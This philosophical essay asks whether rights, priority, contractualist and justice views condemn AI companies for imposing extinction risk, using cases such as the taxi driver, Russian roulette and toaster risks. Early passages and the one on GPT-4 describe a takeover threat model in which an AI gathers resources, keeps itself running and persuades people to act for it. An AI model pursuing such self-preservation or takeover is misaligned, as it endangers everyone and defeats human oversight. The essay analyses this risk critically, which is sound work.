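# Do rights, priority and justice views also condemn imposing extinction risk through AI?

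## What the dispute is about and the ideas it needs

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers should come first. Some prioritize extinction risk, the probability that building advanced AI kills every human being. Others prioritize harms that AI systems already cause, such as hiring software that favours men and medical advice that changes with the patient's race. Critics of the extinction-first position say it rests on multiplying a small probability by billions of deaths, which gives a number so large that the people AI is harming now get overlooked. Safety advocates, who work to prevent an AI catastrophe, reply that a person who learns someone else is gambling with her life can object without multiplying anything.

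In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) gives the usual account of how AI might kill everyone. Developers could build a machine vastly better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world, without making sure that its goals match human ones. Gathering resources and keeping itself running would help such a machine achieve almost any goal, and it could persuade people to act for it where it had no robots. Humanity might not survive a conflict with it.

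### The critics' objection

In *AI and the falling sky*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that headlines about existential risk draw attention away from harms happening now. Existential risk includes extinction and any permanent and drastic loss in the quality of human life. The present harms they list are algorithmic bias, falsehoods that chatbots make up, the displacement of human creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. They cite a preliminary test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. They also point to Mozambique, where about 90% of people lacked internet access and the average household produced no digital data, so systems trained on such data leave Mozambicans out.

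Jecker and colleagues direct their complaint about method at longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists count future people, who may vastly outnumber those now alive. Jecker and colleagues object that theories based on maximising some total can justify unethical means, and that longtermism "can give warrant to sacrificing present people's rights and interests". By their account, William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that the view favours moving resources away from present concerns such as the plight of the global poor. They also distrust some of those raising the alarm, since much of it comes from companies with money in AI. They still want people to take extinction seriously, alongside other urgent concerns.

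AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, objects to the multiplication in its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Loi, Müller and Spielkamp write that when even a 1% chance is multiplied by virtually endless future generations, no harm to present people alone can compete. They think the precision is false because the probabilities come from polls of experts about something without precedent, and nobody can check such judgements against a record of repeated trials, as one can with coin flips. They also think the method is biased, because it easily includes trillions of future lives but hardly includes dignity and justice at all.

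Loi and colleagues instead want a "rights-first, participatory, and evidence-led" approach that would assess how AI systems affect fundamental rights and investigate discrimination, data centres and the conditions of the workers who train AI. They too say they take long-term risks seriously, and they suggest that violating rights now could erode democracy until societies can no longer coordinate against existential threats. They acknowledge that the biases they suspect in longtermist reasoning would need empirical study.

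The little evidence available suggests that attention to extinction does not take support away from other causes. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two preliminary studies from 2023. Grunewald tracked several measures of attention and resources for work on present-day AI harms after two open letters about AI catastrophe that spring, and found what looks like a substantial net increase over the rest of the year. This is weak evidence, because much else happened in AI that year that could have caused the increase. Friedrich ran an experiment in which people who were first exposed to AI safety concerns gave more support to work on present-day problems. The critics' objection does not depend wholly on budgets, however. If it is wrong to let a large enough hypothetical catastrophe override the rights of people harmed by biased software,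 it is wrong even when their cause receives more money.

In short, the advocates reply that someone forced to play Russian roulette has a grievance whose force does not come from the number of other people in the room. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the same image in February 2026, when he accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

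### Expected value and adding across people

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Häggström supposes that releasing a new AI model carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Then 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000, so the release would kill 8,000 people in expectation. Anyone who ranks dangers by expected deaths alone must treat the release as worse than an accident certain to kill 7,000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated, on conservative assumptions, that there could be ten quadrillion future humans. If they are counted too, the same one-in-a-million chance means an expected loss of ten billion lives.

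Häggström does not base his own case on either number. Decision theorists still disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, and he now considers appealing to future generations an impractical detour when everyone now alive is in danger. Leaving out future people removes part of what AlgorithmWatch objects to, but the calculation still involves adding across people, even if only those now alive.

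Aggregation means adding up gains and losses across different people to decide what to do. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, illustrates the problem with it. A large driverless train is heading for an unconscious man on the track. A bystander can stop it by pulling a lever, but this will make all the passengers somewhat late. If being late is a millionth as bad as dying, then with more than a million passengers, aggregation implies that she should let the train run him over. Yet it seems clear that she must pull the lever, however many passengers there are.

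Perhaps no number of delays is ever worse than a death. Curran sets that thought aside and works with a different diagnosis. The delays on a big enough train may well be worse in total, and it is wrong all the same to let the man die, because the passengers' many small claims do not combine into one that outweighs his. A claim here is one person's reason for objecting to an option, and its strength depends on what that person stands to lose. (Some authors say "complaint".)

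The usual reason given for not combining the claims is the separateness of persons, an idea that John Rawls made central to his criticism of utilitarianism in 1971 and that Robert Nozick took up three years later. A patient may accept a painful operation for the sake of better health because the same person bears the pain and enjoys the health. The passengers on the train are separate people, so each is a little late and no one suffers the total delay.

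Views that follow this thought strictly compare claims one pair at a time and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. More moderate versions allow some claims to be added together. Ten people facing quadriplegia may together outweigh one person facing death, because quadriplegia is serious enough to be relevant to a death, whereas lateness is not. An AI catastrophe fits the train case poorly. Each of the eight billion people stands to lose their life, which is as large as claims usually get, but only with some probability, and much depends on how far that probability weakens the claim.

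### Judging a risk, and creating one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives the example of Bob, who lives in a large city and benefits all his life from his own driving and other people's. A car then kills him while he is walking his dog, through no fault of the driver. Judging driving ex ante means looking at each person's prospects beforehand. Bob had a very small chance of dying this way and was nearly certain to benefit greatly, so he had little to complain about. Judging it ex post means looking at how people fare in each possible outcome. In a city of millions, someone will almost certainly die as Bob did, and that person loses their life so that others can have the convenience of driving.

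Both ways of judging have a drawback. Judging ex post makes it hard to permit driving, or any useful activity that will sooner or later kill somebody. Judging ex ante tends to give the same verdict as utilitarianism when everyone faces the same mix of risks and benefits. Curran describes the difference as one between claimants. Ex ante, the claimant is someone we can pick out in advance, such as Bob. Ex post, it is whoever turns out to fit a description such as "the person who dies". Extinction is unusual because either everybody dies or, as far as this danger goes, nobody does, so no unlucky individual dies for the convenience of the rest.

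It also matters where the risk comes from. Häggström imagines a taxi passenger travelling with two close relatives when a drawbridge begins to lift. The driver proposes to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. If he jumped without asking, he would be imposing a risk, because his passengers would face a chance of harm that they would not otherwise face. A resident who declines to pay towards a better barrier on the same bridge fails to reduce a risk that drivers already face. She may be stingy, but most people would judge her very differently from the taxi driver.

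Curran gives an example of failing to reduce a risk from AI. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or he can fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million people, which saves 50 lives in expectation. If Arthur treats the patients, he puts nobody in danger. The critics mostly object to choices like Arthur's about where money and attention go, while the advocates object to companies that behave like the taxi driver. Russell's remark falls somewhere between, because he blames governments for allowing a danger that others create.

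### Four kinds of moral view

The critics discuss rights, disadvantage and injustice more or less together. Moral philosophers have built separate theories around these ideas, and the theories treat risk differently.

A right, on the strict understanding, limits what others may do to its holder even when they could do more good by crossing the limit. Such a limit forbids framing one innocent man even if that would keep two other innocent people out of prison. Nozick called these limits side-constraints, and AlgorithmWatch refers to him when it denies that benefits elsewhere can simply outweigh violations of basic rights. Strict limits are harder to apply to risk, because every driver exposes pedestrians to some. Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something defeats it. On this account, an equitable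 system of risk-taking can defeat the right if it works to the advantage of the person exposed.

Contractualism is T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that some individual could reasonably reject. Whether a person can reasonably reject a principle depends on how living under it would affect her and how the alternatives would affect others. Her objection fails if every alternative would burden someone else more heavily. Only individuals' own reasons count, so the passengers on the train cannot object as a group. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) stresses that these reasons include not only the harm a single act does but also people's reason to want assurance that others will not treat them in certain ways. He now sees "serious problems" in his original formulation, but he still defends the underlying idea that we should be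 able to justify our conduct to each person it affects.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more, morally, the worse off its recipient is. Their view is still aggregative, and it departs from plain expected value only by weighting each person's gains and losses before adding them up. Suppose that a level of well-being counts for its square root. Raising someone from 4 to 9 then adds 1 to the total, while raising someone from 64 to 72 adds about 0.49, so five units for the worse-off person count for more than eight for the better-off one. But if three better-off people would gain eight units each, their gains add about 1.46 in total, which outweighs the worse-off person's gain.

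Derek Parfit used two cases to separate the priority view from Scanlon's contractualism. In the first, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a woman called Blue faces 100 days of pain and many other people face ten days each. Most of us would spare Blue even if that left a larger total of pain among the others. A contractualist explains this by how much Blue stands to lose, and Parfit by how much worse off she would be. In the second case, everyone faces 100 days, and the choice is between sparing Blue all of hers and sparing everyone, including Blue, ten days. Comparing claims one at a time still favours sparing Blue all of her pain, a conclusion Parfit calls clearly false. A prioritarian can add up the benefits and help everyone. Scanlon is inclined to agree that how badly off a person would be can affect the strength of her reasons.

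Corrective justice requires wrongdoers to repair the wrongs they have done to particular victims. Aristotle distinguished it from the fair distribution of goods. A company whose screening software turned away qualified women owes something to those women, and it cannot meet that obligation by doing more good for somebody else. Jecker and colleagues come near this idea when they ask for special attention to groups "historically disadvantaged and marginalised". But they propose a fair transition to societies built around AI, which is more about sharing future risks and benefits than repairing past wrongs. A prioritarian would help a badly off person whatever caused her position, whereas corrective justice depends on the cause because it determines who owes what to whom.

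## The argument that all these views condemn the risk

According to the convergence claim, rights, priority and justice views disagree about a great deal but all agree with expected-value reasoning in taking AI extinction risk seriously. An AI that killed everyone would violate each person's right to life. Each person would also lose about as much as anyone can lose, which is the kind of objection that matters to contractualists. Prioritarians could object that the worst off would die before their lives had got any better. People who care most about repairing injustice could object that extinction would make repair impossible. For example, a company that owed compensation to women its software had turned away could never pay them.

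### Almost any value needs survivors

The simplest argument for convergence appears in *Existential risk as common cause* (2018), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone who thinks that art alone makes life worth living has a reason to prevent extinction, because nobody will make or enjoy art once everyone is dead. The same reasoning applies to friendship, knowledge, justice and most of the other entries on a list of more than a hundred values that the post borrows from Caspar Oesterheld.

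The post admits that this shows only that reducing the risk is good. Reducing it would be the most important thing to do only if extinction were fairly likely fairly soon and people could do something about it. The post also admits that the argument works only within consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its results are. It uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between promoting a value and honouring it. Someone who promotes honesty tries to bring about as much of it as possible and would lie if that made two other people truthful, whereas someone who honours honesty would not lie even then. Kantians and Aristotelians honour values, so the post lists them among those who may be able to ignore the argument. This is a large concession, because people who treat rights as strict limits honour them in this way.

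A commenter on the post pointed out that the argument can also favor extinction, which would end all cruelty and injustice as well as all art. Someone who wanted only the absence of injustice would therefore have a reason to welcome it. A justice view avoids this conclusion only if its aim is something that only living people can have, such as fair treatment or repair.

*Existential risk for non-consequentialists*, an older discussion on the web forum LessWrong, is about the people this argument leaves out. Several participants replied that most non-consequentialists care about results too. They would punish a drunk driver even if he hit no one, but would still think it mattered a great deal whether he did. Another participant cited the political philosopher Michael Sandel, who holds that losing the chain of generations, with its scientific, artistic and religious traditions, would be bad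 beyond what individuals lost. Others doubted that preventing extinction would be the top priority. One said that philosophers who argue on such grounds for keeping humanity going usually appeal to reasons that are no weightier than many everyday ones and "could easily be trumped".

### Ord's five grounds

In *Existential risk*, a chapter of his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) gives several independent reasons to avoid existential catastrophe, hoping to reach a wider range of people. He argues that a catastrophe would destroy everything humanity could still become, and would kill or ruin the people alive at present. It would also betray past generations, who handed down what they had built. What the living owe to the dead is a question about justice across generations. He adds that a civilisation can have virtues and vices, much as a person can, and that one which gambles with its own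 survival lacks prudence. Finally, humans may be the only intelligent life in the universe, in which case their loss would have cosmic significance.

In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord explains the thought about virtue by asking people to take the "perspective of humanity". Besides asking what we should do as individuals or as countries, we should ask what a wiser humanity would do if it took account of all past, present and future generations. From this perspective, it is rash to risk everything for a brief gain. Ord adds the democratic reason that most of the people affected by today's decisions cannot vote on them, because they are children or not yet born. He suggests giving ombudspersons for future generations some power, perhaps even seats in legislatures.

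Rights and justice views can most easily accept the argument about people now alive, since it doesn't depend on claims about future people or the universe. The appeal to humanity's prudence is less secure. A reckless person gambles with her own life for her own benefit, but a few companies building dangerous AI gamble with the lives of others, including Mozambicans who have no internet access and may get little from it. Treating humanity as one imprudent person hides this difference, which the idea of the separateness of persons was meant to capture.

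Most of Ord's grounds are also about how bad a catastrophe would be, whatever its cause. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would kill the same people and destroy the same future. So these grounds help explain why people should prevent extinction, but do less to explain why building AI is wrong.

### The taxi driver and the AI company

Häggström is more interested in the builders. He compares the taxi driver who wants to jump the rising drawbridge with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release the model GPT-5. He thinks each of three differences makes Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. The passengers know that the chance of a fatal crash is 1%, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for the AI. The jump endangers four lives, while the AI endangers eight billion. The driver at least asks his passengers, but Altman has asked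 almost none of the people whose lives he may be risking.

The difference in stakes is less clear than the other two. Häggström grants that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but thinks that the lives at risk matter more. Someone who refuses to add up gains and losses across people cannot rely on there being eight billion people at risk, since each of them has one life to lose, just as each passenger does. She would also have to consider what each person stands to gain, and a cure for a fatal illness is worth much more than five minutes.

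Häggström also describes an earlier gamble of this sort. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Their analysis found this very unlikely, but the report on it ended by calling further work "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, but those in charge did not know that when they went ahead. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 reminds him of this. It described the model as probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources on its own, and said that the risks needed more research, but OpenAI released the model alongside the report. If the physicists did wrong, they did it by going ahead without knowing, regardless of how the test turned out.

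Häggström concludes that companies act impermissibly when they build ever more powerful AI without any meaningful guarantee that it won't kill everyone. He thinks longtermism has considerable merit, but he no longer argues from future generations because the danger to people now alive is reason enough. He also distrusts calculations of expected deaths that include future people. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates of the future population assume that people will settle other galaxies or live as computer simulations. With those numbers, even a 10⁻³⁰ probability of extinction gives an expected death toll in the trillions. Häggström suspects that crossing a street has a higher chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe, so taking the calculations literally would rule out even leaving the house. He adds that his focus on extinction is not meant to play down other reasons for objecting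 to a release.

### Would utilitarians protect humanity?

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that adding up well-being could lead people to accept extinction, whereas the critics worry that it makes people care too much about extinction. Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of well-being, no matter who enjoys it. Suppose AI systems can feel pleasure and get far more of it than humans do from the same electricity. The sum would then be greatest if AIs received everything, leaving nothing for humans.

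The essay cites signs of this thinking among people close to AI development. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have described a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished threats to all intelligent life that began on Earth from threats to humans, and if happy AIs replaced us, only humans would have lost much. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. The essay concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction, but argues that they might risk it. For example, if voters decided to keep humans in charge, utilitarians at a company might release AIs that they trusted to govern better.

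A utilitarian has a good reply to much of this. Safety advocates usually describe a disaster caused by an AI with the wrong goals, and such an AI need not be happy or even conscious. Building it would put all human well-being at risk for a future that might contain no well-being at all. Waiting would sacrifice little by comparison, because humans could still create happy AIs later, whereas nobody could bring back extinct humans. Even if the AIs were certain to be happy, leaving humans a ten-thousandth of the resources would barely lower total well-being, and a utilitarian with the slightest doubt about her own theory should be willing to accept that loss. The essay's answer is that nobody can control the outcome precisely enough to guarantee humans their small share.

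Utilitarians also have reason to distrust themselves when their calculations seem to justify gambling with other people's lives. Ord told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that people who try to do a lot of good can instead do great harm, by taking too many risks or trampling over others. His example was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a failed cryptocurrency exchange.

This reply is convincing about AI as companies now build it, but it depends on the facts. If we had strong evidence that AIs would be vastly happier than humans and that the two could not coexist, a strict total utilitarian would have no objection left. Rights protect humans more securely here, because a person's right not to be killed does not depend on how happy her replacement would be. Prioritarians fall in between. They give less weight to benefits for AIs that are already blissful, but they still add benefits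 up, so enough blissful AIs could outweigh humanity.

*Suicidal Compassion* recommends a different theory, Eigenism, on which we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected with them. This would protect humans from replacement by AIs. But it would also let an engineer in California care less about Mozambicans than about her neighbours, so the critics could hardly accept it.

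### What the protesters object to

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, resigned over the danger that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to the risk surged over the following days. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he also thinks that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems. He is accusing the companies of being reckless and of making a decision that isn't theirs alone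 to make, and he can make both accusations without adding up expected deaths.

Jecker and colleagues distrust alarms raised by companies with money in AI. Coxon is a partial exception. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. However, he still has a stake in OpenAI.

One of his former colleagues, Evan Hubinger, accepted the warning but stayed. Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on giving AI the goals its developers intend, wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) relays Coxon's account of why people at Anthropic carry on. They think they have the best chance of building such AI safely because they expect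 no rival to act as responsibly as they do. On expected value this could be a good defence, since a careful company may lower the total risk by getting there first if somebody is going to build such AI anyway. The defence is harder to accept for someone who thinks that nobody may gamble with other people's lives. A taxi driver can't excuse jumping the bridge by saying that a worse driver was next in the queue, unless his passengers really are safer with him. So people who agree about the size of the danger can still disagree about who may take part in creating it.

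Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon's announcement, comes closest to the philosophers' phrasing. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warns that if the developers carry on as they are, they will "impose an unprecedented level of risk on society".

That October, Yoshua Bengio, whose work on deep learning helped make current AI possible, gave a more personal reason for urging safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he asks researchers to think honestly about whether they should belong to a project that could bring humanity to the edge of disaster. He admits that for a long time he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. After ChatGPT appeared, he found it unbearable to leave his children's and grandchildren's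 future to chance. Bengio is thinking about his own grandchildren and his part in what might happen to them, whereas a utilitarian would count everybody's grandchildren equally.

He also cares about results. He grants that staff inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack, but thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough. He wants them to join efforts such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that stays under human control. In his September speech at the UN Security Council, he had also accused the companies of racing to make their products more powerful while admitting that they pose catastrophic risks.

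### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that every moral view condemns AI extinction risk may mean that imposing the risk is wrong. They may mean that everyone has a strong reason to help reduce it, including people who have nothing to do with AI. Or they may mean that reducing it should come before remedying the harms AI does now. Häggström and Benton argue mainly that AI companies are doing wrong. Ord's grounds better support the claim that everyone has a reason to help.

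Introducing the podcast interview *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, Wiblin (2017) makes the much bolder claim that the welfare of future generations should be our "number one moral concern", whether one's moral framework rests on common sense, consequences or rules. Ranking this concern above all others needs far more support than the observation that no moral view approves of extinction.

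Two examples show how different the claims are. If astronomers discovered an asteroid heading for Earth, nobody would have imposed the risk, so nobody would have done wrong. Yet everyone would have a strong reason to help deflect it, and doing so might well come before everything else. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that people who distinguish killing from failing to save could have no duty to stop an asteroid. Another replied, correctly, that their duty might just be different or weaker. In the second example, a man who drives home drunk does wrong, but that does not settle whether the town council should spend its next million on police patrols or on the hospital.

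A company can stop imposing extinction risk by not building superintelligence. This takes nothing away from the victims of biased software, since the company can still repair its hiring tool. Ranking the two problems becomes necessary only when money or effort is limited, as it is for Arthur, the philanthropist choosing between dying patients and AI security research. Even if he were certain that AI companies are behaving outrageously, he would still need to know how much each option would help, how badly off the people it would help are, and whether he owes any of them something.

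Companies that use biased software also impose it on people without their consent. A woman whose job application it rejects can say that the company had no right to treat her that way, much as Häggström's passenger can say it of the driver. A principle that condemns both this company and one that risks human extinction cannot by itself show which wrong to tackle first. The gravity of a wrong does give other people some reason to prevent it, and few wrongs could be graver than killing everyone. But a ranking also has to take into account that the woman has already lost the job, while the catastrophe may never happen. Jecker and colleagues and AlgorithmWatch both say that they take extinction seriously. They could agree that AI companies are gambling with our lives, and even that all of us should help to stop them, without accepting that work on biased software has to wait.

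## Whether exposing everyone to a risk of death violates their rights

Someone who cares about rights can accuse AI companies of wrongdoing without calculating the expected harm. Every person has a right not to be killed. By building ever more powerful AI, the companies expose everyone to some chance of being killed, and they have asked almost nobody's permission. They therefore violate the rights of nearly everyone alive, and would do so even if only a hundred people lived on Earth.

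A right not to be killed is not enough for this argument, because if all goes well the companies will kill nobody. To accuse them now, one has to say that people also have a right not to have others put their lives at risk. Philosophers have found that right surprisingly hard to state. A review of John Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk* in the online law journal Jotwell suggests that they paid little attention to the subject partly because their standard cases leave out uncertainty. In the trolley case, for example, turning the trolley is certain to kill one person, and not turning it is certain to let five die.

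### From a right against harm to a right against risk

Even Nozick, the philosopher best known for treating rights as strict limits, was unsure how much risk they allow people to impose on others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he pictures a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without her consent, and asks how large a chance of crossing it they may take. One possible answer is to multiply the probability of the harm by its size and forbid the act if the result reaches a fixed amount. But people who believe in natural rights usually think that stealing even a penny violates them. If the fixed amount is a penny's worth of harm, and we value a life at ten million dollars, the rule forbids a one-in-a-billion chance of death. If the amount is larger, the rule permits stealing a penny. Nozick found it difficult to imagine a principled way to decide which risks to forbid.

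Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that the theory of rights had to draw one. In her essay *Imposing Risks*, she imagined turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She thought that she ought not to have caused the death, although she was permitted to turn on the stove. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), she holds that people have a right that others not harm them, and that someone can infringe it without being at fault, but she doubts that they have a similar right against risk. Suppose a man clearing his land throws a log onto the highway, and a woman who walks there every morning sees it in time. If he infringed her right by endangering her, he also infringed the right of everyone else who could have tripped over the log, including someone in Hong Kong who might have changed his plans and flown home. Limiting the right to high risks would not help much. The woman might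 have bruised herself, broken an arm or broken her neck, so the man did not risk any single harm, and there is no such thing as the size of the risk.

Thomson still thinks it wrong to play Russian roulette on a man who never finds out. The simplest explanation is that this imposes a high risk of death on him without justification. The explanation does not mention his rights, so an act can be seriously wrong without infringing any.

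On Thomson's view, if an AI killed everyone, its builders would have infringed everyone's rights. They could not defend themselves by saying that the AI did the killing, since Thomson thinks that people can cause harm through someone else's voluntary act. (In her example, a remark about the heat so enrages the listener that he shoots the mailman in the foot.) But if the AI turned out to be harmless, its builders would have infringed nobody's right to life, however recklessly they had behaved. This is an odd result, because it would be true that they had violated everyone's right to life only once everyone was dead. Critics today can still follow Thomson and say that the companies are acting wrongly, without mentioning rights. Her complaint about the log does not help the companies, because extinction, like roulette, threatens each person with one definite harm.

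Oberdiek tries to explain what people lose when someone puts them at risk but no harm follows. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, Rowe describes Oberdiek's answer as an application of Joseph Raz's idea of autonomy, on which people need enough options to plan their own lives. On this view, a risk can leave them with too few safe options. Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying traps where someone might walk, which makes her less free to choose her path even if she never steps on one. A review in Jotwell objects that this is only a metaphor, because in some cases the person at risk has as many options as before. Rowe denies that a risk in Oberdiek's sense harms anyone, because Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use.

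If Oberdiek is right, extinction risk limits people unusually thoroughly. A walker who hears about the traps can take another path, but nobody could escape a hostile superintelligence by moving to another country. But people almost everywhere could already die in a nuclear war, so AI companies are adding to dangers that nobody could fully escape.

### The paralysis problem

If people have a right against every risk, almost everything anyone does will infringe it. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, discusses this as the "Paralysis Problem". Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of a woman making toast. Her toaster could start a fire that kills the man next door, though the chance may be one in billions, and he plainly has no right that she go without toast.

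In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker uses the problem against people who oppose AI because of duties or rights. We accept that we may run someone over on the way to work or give a friend the flu by talking to him, and even that playing outside could expose us to a disease that ends humanity. These opponents of AI therefore have to say that its risk is too large. Decker replies that once they argue about numbers, they have "acceded to consequentialism".

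A right against only high risks would allow people to make toast, but Smith describes two cases that count against it. Suppose the right begins at a chance of one in 500,000. A woman picks one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, knowing that only one chamber in one of them is loaded, and fires at a sleeping man's head. The chance that she kills him is one in 600,000, so on this view she has not infringed his right, yet no amount of fun could justify firing the gun. In the second case, a man must dispose of a toxic chemical. If he pours it into the pond he shares with a neighbour, she faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he pours it into a river, each of a million people downstream faces a one-in-a-million chance. A threshold between those two figures would protect the neighbour but nobody downstream, even though the chance of harming at least one person there is about 63%.

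AI companies cannot use the second loophole. In the river example, each person's risk is small because the danger is spread over people who would be harmed separately. In an extinction everyone dies together, so any given person's chance of dying is the same as the chance that somebody dies.

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, keeps the right against every risk but denies that rights are absolute. A woman who suddenly needs a drug to stay alive may take some from the supply of a neighbour who is away, but she owes him compensation. The more an act burdens the person whose right it infringes, the more good it must do to be justified. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the probability of the harm by its size, so a 1% chance of a 100-unit harm counts the same as a 10% chance of a 10-unit harm. An ordinary drive therefore needs very little justification,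 while speeding needs a reason such as a critically injured passenger. In normal circumstances, no amount of good could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

This is a good answer to Decker, because it shows how a theory of rights can take numbers into account without becoming consequentialist. McCarthy thinks the good must be greater than the burden on the right-holder, probably much greater, and that perhaps at least one person must gain more than the right-holder loses. A consequentialist would reject both conditions, because she requires only that the total gain exceed the total loss.

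However, if making toast infringes the right of the man next door, and the pleasure of eating it is enough to justify the infringement, the right must be weak. Philosophers call this the cheapening of rights. An opponent of AI who relies on McCarthy can't object only that the companies infringe everyone's rights, because people who make toast infringe rights too. She also has to say how large the risk is. Her case therefore depends on the probability of a catastrophe about as much as an expected-value argument does, although it doesn't depend on how many people would die.

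McCarthy suggests that roulette is worse than driving, even at the same odds, because the player intends to put someone at risk. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who will get a slice of toast if he fires one of the 100,000 revolvers at his neighbour. The man wants only the toast, but he behaves hardly better than someone who fires for fun. If this is right, AI companies cannot excuse themselves by saying that they intend only to make useful products.

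Smith proposes judging risks by what would be normal as well as by what is probable. Roughly, if a toaster burns down a building, something has gone wrong that calls for an explanation, such as a faulty wire. If a revolver chosen at random goes off, nothing has malfunctioned. By this standard, how one judges the risk from AI depends on how one expects AI to turn out. Häggström thinks that a very capable AI may pursue goals of its own unless its developers prevent this, and on that view a catastrophe would be more like the revolver going off. Someone who expects current training methods to produce well-behaved AI would compare a catastrophe to the toaster fire.

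Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill give a more radical version of the problem, known as the paralysis argument. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child later that day. The delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person comes into existence. That person and her descendants will affect countless others, causing some people to die young who would have had long lives and saving others who would have died. If it is worse to cause harm than to let it happen, and if reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them, then the lives saved do not make up for the lives lost, and the driver should have stayed at home. Mogensen and MacAskill conclude that people who accept these principles ought, by their own standards, to become longtermists.

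If the argument were sound, shoppers would be doing wrong too, so a theory of rights could not single out AI companies. But the argument would also make it wrong to have a child, which affects later generations in the same way, and few people who believe in strict duties think that having children is wrong. It would even make it wrong to save humanity from extinction, because whoever secured a long future would help to cause the harm in it. A better response is to ask whether an act makes harm more likely. As far as anyone can tell, the shopper is as likely to prevent a given death as to cause it, but a company that builds dangerous AI raises the chance of death for people who already exist.

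### A fair exchange of risks

Nozick discusses Charles Fried's explanation of why people are allowed to drive, which is that people would agree to let others impose normal risks of death on them in return for the right to do the same. Nozick points out that this exchange is not perfectly fair, because a child killed by a car never got to drive.

Hansson similarly requires a fair system of risk-taking to benefit each person exposed. This condition solves the paralysis problem without a cut-off. The man next door also makes toast, and he is better off in a society where people may do so without asking their neighbours. The woman with 100,000 revolvers gives the sleeping man nothing, so she wrongs him even though the risk to him is only one in 600,000.

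To apply the condition to AI, we need to know who gains, who is in danger and who decides. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends starting with these roles and then examining how people combine them. The head of an AI company has all three roles, since he would die in the catastrophe too. An office worker who uses a chatbot faces the risk and gets some benefit, but decides nothing. A Mozambican farmer without internet access faces the same risk and has so far gained little or nothing.

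The farmer has the strongest complaint. Her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is as high as anyone's, and she cannot impose a comparable risk on the people in California who impose this one on her. Defenders of the companies could reply that the relevant system is technological progress as a whole. The farmer benefits from vaccines that other people took risks to develop, and AI may one day cure a disease that would have killed her. Decker goes further, arguing that everyone will die anyway unless advanced AI prevents it. Nick Bostrom similarly compares building advanced AI to risky surgery for a fatal illness. If AI did offer everyone a much longer life at a modest risk, it could meet Hansson's condition.

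At present it does not. Nobody has guaranteed the farmer a share of the benefits, and she could reasonably ask why the companies cannot develop the same cures more slowly and more safely. A fair system also needs time, so that someone who loses from one risk can gain from another. Extinction would end the system, and no later gain could make up for the loss.

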